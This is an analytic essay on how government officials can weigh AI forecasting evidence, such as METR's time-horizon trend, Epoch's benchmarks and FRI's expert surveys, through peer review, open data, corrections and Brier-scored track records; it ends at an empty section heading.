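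The European Commission's Better Regulation Toolbox applies when Commission staff prepare an impact assessment or evaluate an existing law. They must look for the best available evidence and be open about its limits. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board then examines the draft impact assessment. Officials in London or Brussels can use a METR preprint that no journal has accepted if they check it themselves and explain why it is good enough for the purpose.

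### One METR figure in three documents

Suppose that a US official wants to use METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months.

METR's seven-month doubling figure can reach the most people through the formats with the fewest checks. If the head of an agency cites it in a speech and the agency publishes the speech, the ordinary quality standard may apply, and someone could ask for a correction if, say, the speaker claimed that AI's "intelligence" doubles every seven months. The duty to conduct peer review probably doesn't apply, because a line in a speech is seldom the principal basis for a decision. The rules are looser still for a press release, which doesn't count as dissemination, and for a link to METR's page, because the bulletin doesn't cover hyperlinks to other people's information.

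The agency then uses the figure in a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. The bulletin exempts the analysis as a whole, because other parts of government already review it, but not the data and models inside it. If the result depends on the doubling time, as in the $100 million example, the agency has to decide whether the NeurIPS review was adequate. It would be safer to ask several specialists whether the trend suits this use. Vought told agencies to have reviewers examine how much their conclusions depend on assumptions, which here would mean trying doubling times of both seven months and four. The agency must also explain METR's data and method to the public and certify in the rulemaking record that it followed the bulletin.

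The peer-reviewed paper supports the seven-month figure. Newsroom America's four-month figure comes from later work, so an official can't cite the paper's peer review to defend it. The seven-month figure might be out of date, and the four-month figure might not have been formally reviewed by anyone outside METR. An official could reasonably present both and explain this difference.

Finally, an intelligence analyst cites the figure in a classified assessment. Circulating a document within government isn't dissemination, so the bulletin doesn't apply. Even if the government published the assessment, it could claim the national security exemption where peer review would interfere with secrecy or speed. Intelligence Community Directive 203 still requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions, and Directive 206 requires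 them to cite sources. The analyst can cite an unreviewed METR update, but ought to say that it is unreviewed and that the forecast assumes the trend will continue. The exemption would not automatically cover a public rule that a regulator later based on the same assessment.

Almost none of the written rules bind members of Congress, so a member could quote the figure at a hearing without considering them. The Information Quality Act and OMB's documents apply to federal agencies, and the intelligence directives apply to intelligence agencies. Legislators are free to demand peer review from NIST and still cite an anonymous blog post themselves. Their staff may have stricter habits, but the law doesn't require them.

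### Which papers have had peer review

The forecasting groups' peer-reviewed work is mostly in conference proceedings. METR's time-horizon paper appeared at NeurIPS nearly nine months after its preprint. METR's RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks, took about eight months, from November 2024 to the ICML conference in July 2025. FRI's ForecastBench, which tests how well AI models predict events, took about seven months, from September 2024 to the ICLR conference in April 2025. Epoch's study of whether AI developers will run out of human-written text took almost two years, from October 2022 to ICML in July 2024, and was substantially revised in that time.

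These are research papers with a method that a referee can examine. Officials are more likely to come across web pages, such as *AI 2027*. So a group can truthfully say that it publishes peer-reviewed research even when no referee has reviewed the chart in an official's briefing.

### What review catches and what delay costs

According to the Office of Management and Budget, reviewers can find oversights and inconsistencies, filter out biases and push authors to admit limitations. For a time-horizon study, they might ask how METR chose its tasks, whether its human testers were typical and what happens to the trend without the earliest models. They would be less able to catch a mistake in the raw data, and neither they nor the authors can know whether the trend will continue.

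OMB considers both the benefits of peer review and its drawbacks, which include delay. In a paper on AI progress, a statement that the best model has a 110-minute horizon may be out of date within months, while the method for estimating horizons can stay useful for years. It therefore makes sense to have referees review the method closely once, and then let the group publish new results from it immediately.

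Governments already do this with their own statistics. The bulletin exempts routine figures from federal statistical agencies, such as the monthly unemployment rate, because peer review would delay each release too long. METR's updates look similar, although they don't qualify for the exemption. The comparison only works while the method stays the same, and the new kinds of task in METR's latest update warrant a fresh review. Vought likewise told agencies to conduct a second review when influential information changes significantly.

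OMB recommends early review for a similar reason. Experts can examine the choice of data and the design of a model while both are still easy to change, before anyone has spent months producing results. A forecasting group could ask for comments on its tasks or survey questions before the work begins. That would have been the best time to catch the wording problem in FRI's LEAP survey.

A forecast can also be good when an agency publishes it and turn out wrong later. When OMB wrote its guidelines, it considered whether agencies would have to correct old weather forecasts after new data came in, and said they need only make corrections that suit the nature and timeliness of the information. By the same reasoning, an agency that accurately cited METR's trend in 2025 wouldn't have to withdraw its report each time a new model came out, though it would be foolish to base a new decision on the old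 number.

### Substitutes for a journal

The closest substitute for journal peer review is a review that the official or the forecasting group commissions. A few specialists can comment on a short report in weeks, and the official can ask them about the report's intended use, which a journal would not do. The weakness is that whoever commissions the review also picks the reviewers. RAND faced this problem when it defended its biosecurity report. A group can reduce the problem by letting an outside body choose the reviewers and by publishing their comments in full, including hostile ones.

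For an important question, an agency can ask the National Academy of Sciences to review its draft, or it can rely on an existing Academy report. OMB accepts either in place of the usual procedure. Either option would give an AI forecast far more authority, but the Academy may not have a recent report on the question, and commissioning a review takes time.

Public critique is faster than peer review and free for officials. Fithian, Naam and titotal did much of what referees do when they examined METR's and FRI's work, and they did it publicly, so officials can read both the objections and any replies.

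Nobody has to criticise a paper, so a lack of public criticism is weak evidence that a forecast is sound. Serious errors in a dull database may go unreported because no blogger finds it interesting. Similarly, OMB does not accept public comments on proposed rules as a substitute for peer review, because the people who know most about a subject may never write in. Public critics also vary a lot in expertise, and an official who can't follow the statistics may be unable to tell whether a confident objection is decisive.

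An error bounty pays people who find mistakes, which gives them a reason to check the dull parts. It works best when a mistake is easy to prove, such as a wrong date in a database, a bug in code or a citation that doesn't support its claim. It works badly for the bigger questions about AI forecasts, because reasonable people can disagree about whether, for example, software tasks represent real work, and the group paying the bounty would have to decide whether its own assumption was an error. An official should ask how many error reports the group has received and how many it has paid for, since a bounty that few people have heard of is very weak evidence that the work is sound.

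Once an agency has published a figure, critics can use the Information Quality Act to request a correction. Vought told agencies to respond within 120 days, unless the requester agrees to wait longer, and to answer arguments about data quality point by point. The agency can't ignore a request as it could a blog post. But if time horizons double every four months, METR's measurement could be out of date by almost a factor of two before the agency explains whether it was originally right.

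### A quality standard as a political weapon

On 4 May 2026, eleven members of Congress used the language of Gold Standard Science to attack the National Academies, which include the body whose reports OMB presumes to be adequately reviewed. In a letter (Office of Rep. Burlison, 2026), they objected that a chapter on climate science in a manual that helps judges assess scientific evidence had received no "fully independent, meaningful peer review" from scientists with differing views. They also alleged that its authors had ties to people involved in lawsuits against oil companies, and had copied much of the chapter from an article they wrote with a lawyer in such cases.

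The members asked the Department of Transportation and OMB, which Vought now heads, to investigate whether to suspend or bar the Academies from all federal funding under their control. The department, the Academies' largest federal funder, gave them $84 million in 2024. The Federal Judicial Center, which had helped fund the manual, had already removed the chapter from its online version after 27 state attorneys general complained.

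The manual's authors defended its peer review as "extensive and rigorous" in an open letter, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Academies kept the chapter on their website. So the chapter had been reviewed, and the dispute was about whether the reviewers were independent and varied enough.

Some of the complaint deserves an answer. In its bulletin, OMB asks agencies to choose reviewers with a range of scientific perspectives and says competing views can sharpen a review. If the authors did reuse an article they had written with a lawyer in pending cases, judges would want to know. But the members inferred from the reviewer list that nobody had seriously challenged the chapter, and they did not show which scientific claims were wrong as a result. The proposed punishment was also far broader than the alleged fault, because it would have cut off money for unrelated work on transport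 even though a bad chapter can be corrected or withdrawn.

Demanding reviewers who disagree is useful when it makes somebody look for missing objections, but opponents can abuse the demand when no choice of reviewers could satisfy it. Any panel on AI forecasts will leave out some view, because experts disagree about how fast AI is advancing, whether benchmarks measure anything useful and whether anyone can forecast the subject at all. An opponent can always name the missing view and call the review biased. The House Science Committee's complaint about self-referential research could be abused in the same way, although the members of both parties who wrote it asked for a briefing and better standards rather than a ban on funding.

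An agency can protect itself to some extent by including a known sceptic among the reviewers of a METR or Epoch figure and publishing the sceptic's comments. That won't satisfy an opponent who mainly dislikes the conclusion. Forecasting groups funded by donations have little federal money to lose in such a dispute, but the agencies that cite them have budgets and grants to defend. A cautious civil servant might leave a sound forecast out of an assessment just to avoid defending its peer review.

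## Whether the data and methods can be checked

An official who would rather not depend on referees can ask whether anyone outside the group could redo the work. Openness has four levels. A "stated" result is published with little supporting detail. A "described" result comes with enough explanation for a specialist to judge the method. A "released" result also comes with data and code that anyone can download. A "reproduced" result is one that an outsider has worked out again from that data and code.

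Reproduction shows only that a group did its calculations correctly on the data it had. Checking the data themselves requires collecting them again, which costs far more. For METR's time horizons, that would mean paying skilled people to do the tasks and running the AI models on them again. A group can also be open about some steps but not others, so METR's time horizons get two ratings below.

| Product | Openness | What outsiders can't easily check |
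|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Reproduced (calculation); described (test runs) | About 85% of the tasks, which are private |
| Epoch's database of AI models | Released | Details that developers keep secret |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Released; outsiders have reused the code | Scores that Epoch takes from other testers |
| Epoch's FrontierMath | Described | 326 of the 338 problems, which are private |
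| FRI's ForecastBench | Released | Little, since the outcomes are public too |
| FRI's expert panel (LEAP) | Described | How individual answers produce the medians |
| *AI 2027* | Described | The story as a whole, which nobody can rerun |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, links to its analysis code and raw data. Outsiders have used them to reanalyze METR's results. Gus Hamilton fitted a different type of curve, which METR later included in its own comparison of methods. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, refits the public data and disputes METR's 80% horizons. A statistician who works with METR replied that the post's approach to those horizons was correct.

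Epoch lets anyone reuse its databases if they give credit. It updates its data on AI models daily, and each entry has notes on how Epoch estimated the computing power used in training, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If a developer has published the figure, Epoch uses it. Otherwise, Epoch estimates it from, for example, the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels how uncertain the estimate is. A regulator setting a compute threshold can therefore see which models near the threshold have only estimated figures.

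The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the whole model, which predicts how well an AI model with capability C will do on a benchmark with difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here α reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The index has no natural unit, so an official can't interpret it without knowing that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 10 points is half the distance between those two models. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch's public code to work out how precisely different benchmarks measure capability.

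FRI is more open with ForecastBench than with LEAP. For ForecastBench, it releases the code, the questions, the forecasts with their rationales and the outcomes, according to the conference slides for *ForecastBench* (2025). For LEAP, it publishes the full list of questions and a report with medians and quartiles. One reader spotted the mistake over "rapid" progress, and titotal confirmed it, using only the exact wording of the question, but readers can't recalculate a median from what FRI publishes. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia solves this problem in its survey of economic forecasters by publishing each economist's answers under an identification number, according to its *Survey of Professional Forecasters*. LEAP's experts might be easier to identify from their answers, but the same method could work for most questions.

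*AI 2027* does not fit the scale well because anyone can read every step of the story, but there is no single number to recompute. An official who wants to use a date from a scenario should ask for the calculation behind it and rate that calculation separately.

### Why test tasks stay private

AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test question and its answer, a model may recall the answer instead of working it out, and its score will then measure memory. Publishing a whole test can therefore make it useless for evaluating later models.

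METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks: one of the 66 shortest, 28 of the 157 in its general software set and all five machine-learning research tasks. It asks developers not to train on them. To test models that anyone can download, METR uses only computing providers that agree to keep no data. Epoch lets people read full records of many of its test runs after they solve a puzzle that keeps out automated programs. For FrontierMath, it shows only records for public questions.

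Keeping a test's tasks secret doesn't fully protect it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell, and that each task's topic was public. A company could train its model on similar tasks, even without meaning to, and raise the model's time horizon more than its general ability.

METR can look for signs of this by leaving out the public tasks. When it did so in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done very well on the five public research tasks that were removed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks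 found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that a handful of tasks had a large effect. This is plausible, because the model also did well on other tasks of the same kind, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement about its training data.

An official who can't see the private tasks can still read the public ones and consider whether they resemble the work that a policy concerns. The official can also ask for the results with and without the public tasks, as METR reported here. For an important decision, a government could send its own specialists to inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Britain is well placed to do this, because METR and Epoch both run their tests on Inspect, free software that the UK's AI Security Institute developed.

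When METR moved from its own testing system to Inspect, it tested five models on both, using the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's score changed little, from 289 minutes to 270, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by about a third, from 122 to 164. An official should therefore not make much of a gap of a third between two models if different teams tested them.

### Recomputing the doubling time

The most useful check needs only a calculator. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives these 50% horizons for models released in 2025.

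| Model | Release date | Horizon (minutes) | Interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 16 April | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 320 | 170–729 |

For any two models, the doubling time is

days between releases × log 2 / log (later horizon / earlier horizon)

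From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes in 273 days, which is about 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, it grew from 214 to 320 minutes in 109 days, which is 0.58 of a doubling, or a rate of one every 188 days. Both calculations are correct and end with the same model, so someone could make AI progress look fast or slow by choosing the starting model.

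The intervals make these figures even less certain. The doubling time would be 61 days if Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at the bottom of its interval and Claude Opus 4.5 at the top, and about 400 days in the opposite case. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because both models took the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. But the intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap so much that, taken by themselves, they don't show that the horizon grew. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly argues that the growth is clear over several years but not over short periods.

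A fitted trend is more reliable because it uses all the models. A reader can find it by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drawing the straight line closest to the points. For the five models in the table, the horizon on this line doubles every 118 days.

Access to the data lets readers check how much a trend depends on a single measurement. In January, METR added new tasks and raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. With the old estimate, the doubling time from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 would have been 90 days instead of 188, and the doubling time for the five-model trend would have been 128 days instead of 118.

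METR's own trends use more models and longer periods. It found a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 88.6 days since 2024. The 88.6-day figure is shorter than the 118 days for 2025 partly because horizons rose so fast just before 2025. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of only about five minutes on the new tasks. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 110 days. So outsiders can get close to METR's results, and most of the disagreement about speed comes from the choice of period.

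METR's estimate depends partly on the choice of tasks. Its doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. METR wrote that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, and that this happens when a group updates a test without rigid rules for choosing tasks. It also described progress as "20% more rapid" with the new tasks, but a doubling time about 21% shorter means a growth rate about 26% higher. Readers can find this minor error only because METR published both doubling times.

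### What the corrections changed

The horizons in the January table are now slightly out of date. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

For each AI model, METR looks for the curve that makes the model's actual passes and failures most likely. Until the correction, its code also penalised steep curves. Statisticians often add a penalty of this kind, called regularization, to stop a curve from following random noise, but METR had no good reason to prefer flat curves here. The slope matters because

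50% horizon = 80% horizon × 4^(1/β)

where β is larger when the success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model has an 80% horizon of one hour. If β is 0.65, the 50% horizon is 8.4 hours. If a penalty flattens the curve so that β is 0.60, the 50% horizon becomes 10.1 hours, although the model has not improved at all.

The calculation from the January table still roughly holds after the correction. If the correction cut Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time calculated from the two models would rise from 113 days to 130.

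METR then tested other reasonable choices, and most of them also reduce recent 50% horizons. Oddly, when METR pretended that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The extra passes made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. An official should be wary of quoting a horizon of about 12 hours to the minute, because better performance on short tasks could have lowered it by a quarter.

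METR's disclosures also show that it has few measurements of how long its longest tasks take people. Of the 31 tasks that should take a skilled person at least eight hours, it measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. Before the January update, it had measured six out of 14. METR later calculated that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task that it lists at eight hours might well take two hours or 32.

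METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. When METR added long tasks in January, the top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central figure to 2.3 times, even though METR was relying more heavily on estimated times. The narrower interval is partly justified, because more tasks reduce the effect of chance. But METR thinks errors in task times could be inflating the horizons of the most capable models. One rough estimate is that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25–40% lower, though METR is very unsure of this. Measuring more human times would help, but it is expensive. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original study's authors said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

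Epoch's correction of FrontierMath was larger. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It released a new version on 12 June, after people had checked the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose, but the ranking of AI models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

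Almost all the problems were private, so outsiders could not have found most of these errors. They relied on Epoch to check, or on OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to part of it. The errors also affected other groups' work. FRI had asked its panel whether AI would "saturate" FrontierMath by 2030, meaning solve nearly all the problems. That is harder to judge if the answer key contains errors.

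### Whether a correction should raise or lower trust

Evidence is lacking on how officials react to corrections like these, but a correction should lower their trust in the old figure. A FrontierMath score from the first version is no longer good evidence that AI is bad at mathematics, since some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. Officials also have reason to think less of the checks Epoch made before releasing the benchmark, because an error rate of 42% is too high to be bad luck.

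A correction can still be a good reason to trust a group's later work more. Epoch searched for errors in a test that few others could see, and announced a problem it found before it had a solution. METR published the incorrect formula, its replacement and a long list of remaining doubts. If a group has never published a correction, it may make fewer mistakes or it may not be looking for them.

METR's mistake made recent AI models look more capable than they were, while FrontierMath's errors made models look less capable. Officials would have reason to suspect bias if every mistake by groups that worry about AI had exaggerated its progress. These two cases don't suggest such bias, but they are too few to rule it out.

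It also matters whether the correction changes a decision. The METR correction changes the estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon by much less than the width of the estimate's uncertainty interval. An official who used the whole interval would have little to change, but one who used only the central figure might have to redo the work. Both would first have to hear about the correction. METR lists it on its results page and in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but nobody will update the old number in a minister's briefing unless the person who wrote the briefing recorded where the number came from.

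### Company reports and academic papers

AI companies often publish a test score without enough detail for anyone to repeat the test. Anthropic claimed that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings, but it often can't find the exact cause of such gaps because testers don't report the instructions they gave the model. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic cheated, but it does mean an official shouldn't chart a company's score alongside Epoch's as if the two were comparable.

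Something similar happened with FrontierMath in 2025. OpenAI's announcement of its o3-mini model included one score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. When Epoch ran the benchmark itself, the model scored 11%. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch's team wrote that they didn't know what explained the higher score and were fairly sure the public couldn't get that performance from the model.

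A company can also start with open methods and produce a result that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic adapted Epoch's public code for its own version of the Capabilities Index, but most of the benchmarks it added are internal, according to notes on Epoch AI on Hugo Bowne's website. The two indexes share a name and a formula, but their scores are not directly comparable. Companies may have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting private tests, but an outside official still has to treat the result as stated or described, not as released.

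Philanthropy-funded work differs less from academic papers, because some of it is also published as academic papers. METR's NeurIPS paper links to the code for its figures, and ForecastBench is also a conference paper. Referees seldom rerun a study, so an unreviewed figure with public data may have been checked more than a reviewed figure without it. A US agency that must show the public how to reproduce its conclusions would find this much easier with METR's data than with FrontierMath's private problems.

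Academic papers have the advantage of not changing after publication. Epoch's file on AI models can change overnight, and a civil servant who returns to METR's page a month later may find a different number. To keep a fixed record, they can save a copy of the data and write down the version and date. Both groups make this fairly easy. METR keeps a dated list of updates, and Epoch still offers the first version of FrontierMath alongside the corrected one.

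### Open data on the wrong question

Rerunning METR's code will reproduce its results, but it won't show whether the tasks resemble the work an official cares about. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original study's authors, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can mark them. METR compares the AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because an experienced employee would often be much faster. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

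Human working time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An official who wants to know whether AI can do a particular two-hour job therefore learns little from the horizon. The model's results on the most similar tasks in the data would be more useful.

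The Epoch Capabilities Index has a related problem because it puts every ability on one scale. An AI model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a computer can score the same as one that is fairly good at both, and a labour ministry and a cybersecurity agency would care about that difference. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index to four separate skills, since some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI.

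Public data can also mislead when they are incomplete. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it doesn't have the capacity to test them all. When it last updated the page in May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An official who sees no new high score in the file can't conclude that progress has slowed, because METR may not have tested the latest models.

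## Whether past forecasts came true

Although officials can't tell from open data whether a trend will continue, they can look up a group's past predictions and compare them with what happened.

### Claims that anyone can score

A forecast can be checked against events only if it has a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. For example, the betting exchange Kalshi promised to settle *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* as "yes" if an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, before 1 January 2026. It also named two organisations that would verify the result. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) concerns the same contest, but the word "open-source" narrows what counts, so a model that its developer keeps private could win gold without settling the question.

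Vaguer forecasts are harder to score, as the round-up *2025 in AI predictions* shows. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" within a year. The reviewer rated this mostly false, but found it difficult to judge because AI is so much better at some things than others. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. None did, so readers can calculate how far off the forecast was.

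Vague forecasters have an advantage if officials only count mistakes. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed story is valuable even if that story is unlikely.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

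The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. Some tournaments add together the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so an official should check the scale before comparing two groups. Both groups also need to have answered the same questions, since some are much easier than others.

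In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the IMO by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The Brier scores are

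superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both scores are very poor, but one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in every 43 tries, so a good forecaster who answers hundreds of questions should expect a few results like this. The experts' better score doesn't show that they had better judgement, either. If the true chance in 2022 was 5%, the superforecasters' 2.3% was closer to it than the experts' 8.6%, but the experts still scored better because the event happened.

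### What FRI's forecasters got right and wrong

Forecasters also did poorly on three other XPT questions, which asked how well AI would score on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, including the IMO one, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and experts gave 24.6%. If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier scores are about 0.82 and 0.58, so both groups would have done far better by answering 50% every time. The four results are not independent evidence, however, because the rapid improvement of language models explains all of them.

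The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall much further than it did. For 2024, the median expert forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the median superforecaster forecast was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

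By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. Officials who receive an expert forecast should therefore compare it with an extension of the past trend.

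These scores measure the accuracy of the people FRI surveyed. FRI's job is to ask suitable people clear questions and report their answers accurately, and a well-run survey can still produce a bad forecast. An official can reasonably trust FRI's account of what experts believe while doubting that the experts are right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) newer panel, LEAP, also seems to be underestimating AI progress. In November and December 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score was on an earlier set of problems, from the third quarter of 2025, but FRI says the question will resolve at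 33% or higher.

The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but the 33% is a rough measurement. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems, so the uncertainty interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The reader added that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had.

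### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

A survey of forecasters who expected AI to advance quickly produced better results. AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends to the public, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which Epoch AI wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

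| Question | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
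| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

A forecast of no change would have beaten the median forecast only on the question about public concern. These forecasters worry about AI more than most people do, yet they underestimated its progress on several benchmarks and underestimated AI revenue by almost half. Someone who dismissed their forecasts as alarmist would have predicted 2025 poorly, at least on those questions.

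The benchmark results still don't justify the forecasters' longer-term expectations. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about how well those scores reflect real work. The FrontierMath result also dates from before Epoch corrected that benchmark.

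The survey asked forecasters for the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category in April. OpenAI controlled the answers to all four questions because it sets both the ratings and the categories, so a regulator should be cautious about treating those answers as measures of danger.

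### Metaculus before and after the event

Metaculus forecasts have also put AI milestones too late, though not always by much. The median forecast for *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), which is about the programming contest, not the mathematical one, was 28 November 2025. Metaculus settled the question with a date of 3 February 2025, just inside the earliest quarter of the forecast distribution. If a crowd is well calibrated, a quarter of outcomes should fall in that range, so the error is unremarkable. Only 42 people had made a forecast.

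The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a better comparison, tracking forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. They still underestimated it in the second year, though machine-learning researchers had improved by then. These results and those of the XPT are a reason not to assume that superforecasters' skill extends to AI benchmarks.

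A forecast's score also depends on when it was made. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an essay by a product manager at Metaculus, gives the crowd's forecast as 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The Brier scores for those three forecasts are 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09, so someone who reports only the last one can make the crowd look much more accurate than it was in December.

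The essay presents this as a success because newspapers were publishing contradictory opinions while the crowd gave a single number that moved in the right direction. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb count it against Metaculus. They note that US intelligence was calling the risk "notable" in early December and later "very high", while Metaculus didn't pass 50% until mid-February. The agencies seem to have been quicker, but nobody can calculate their Brier score because they didn't use numbers.

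### AI 2027, marked by its authors

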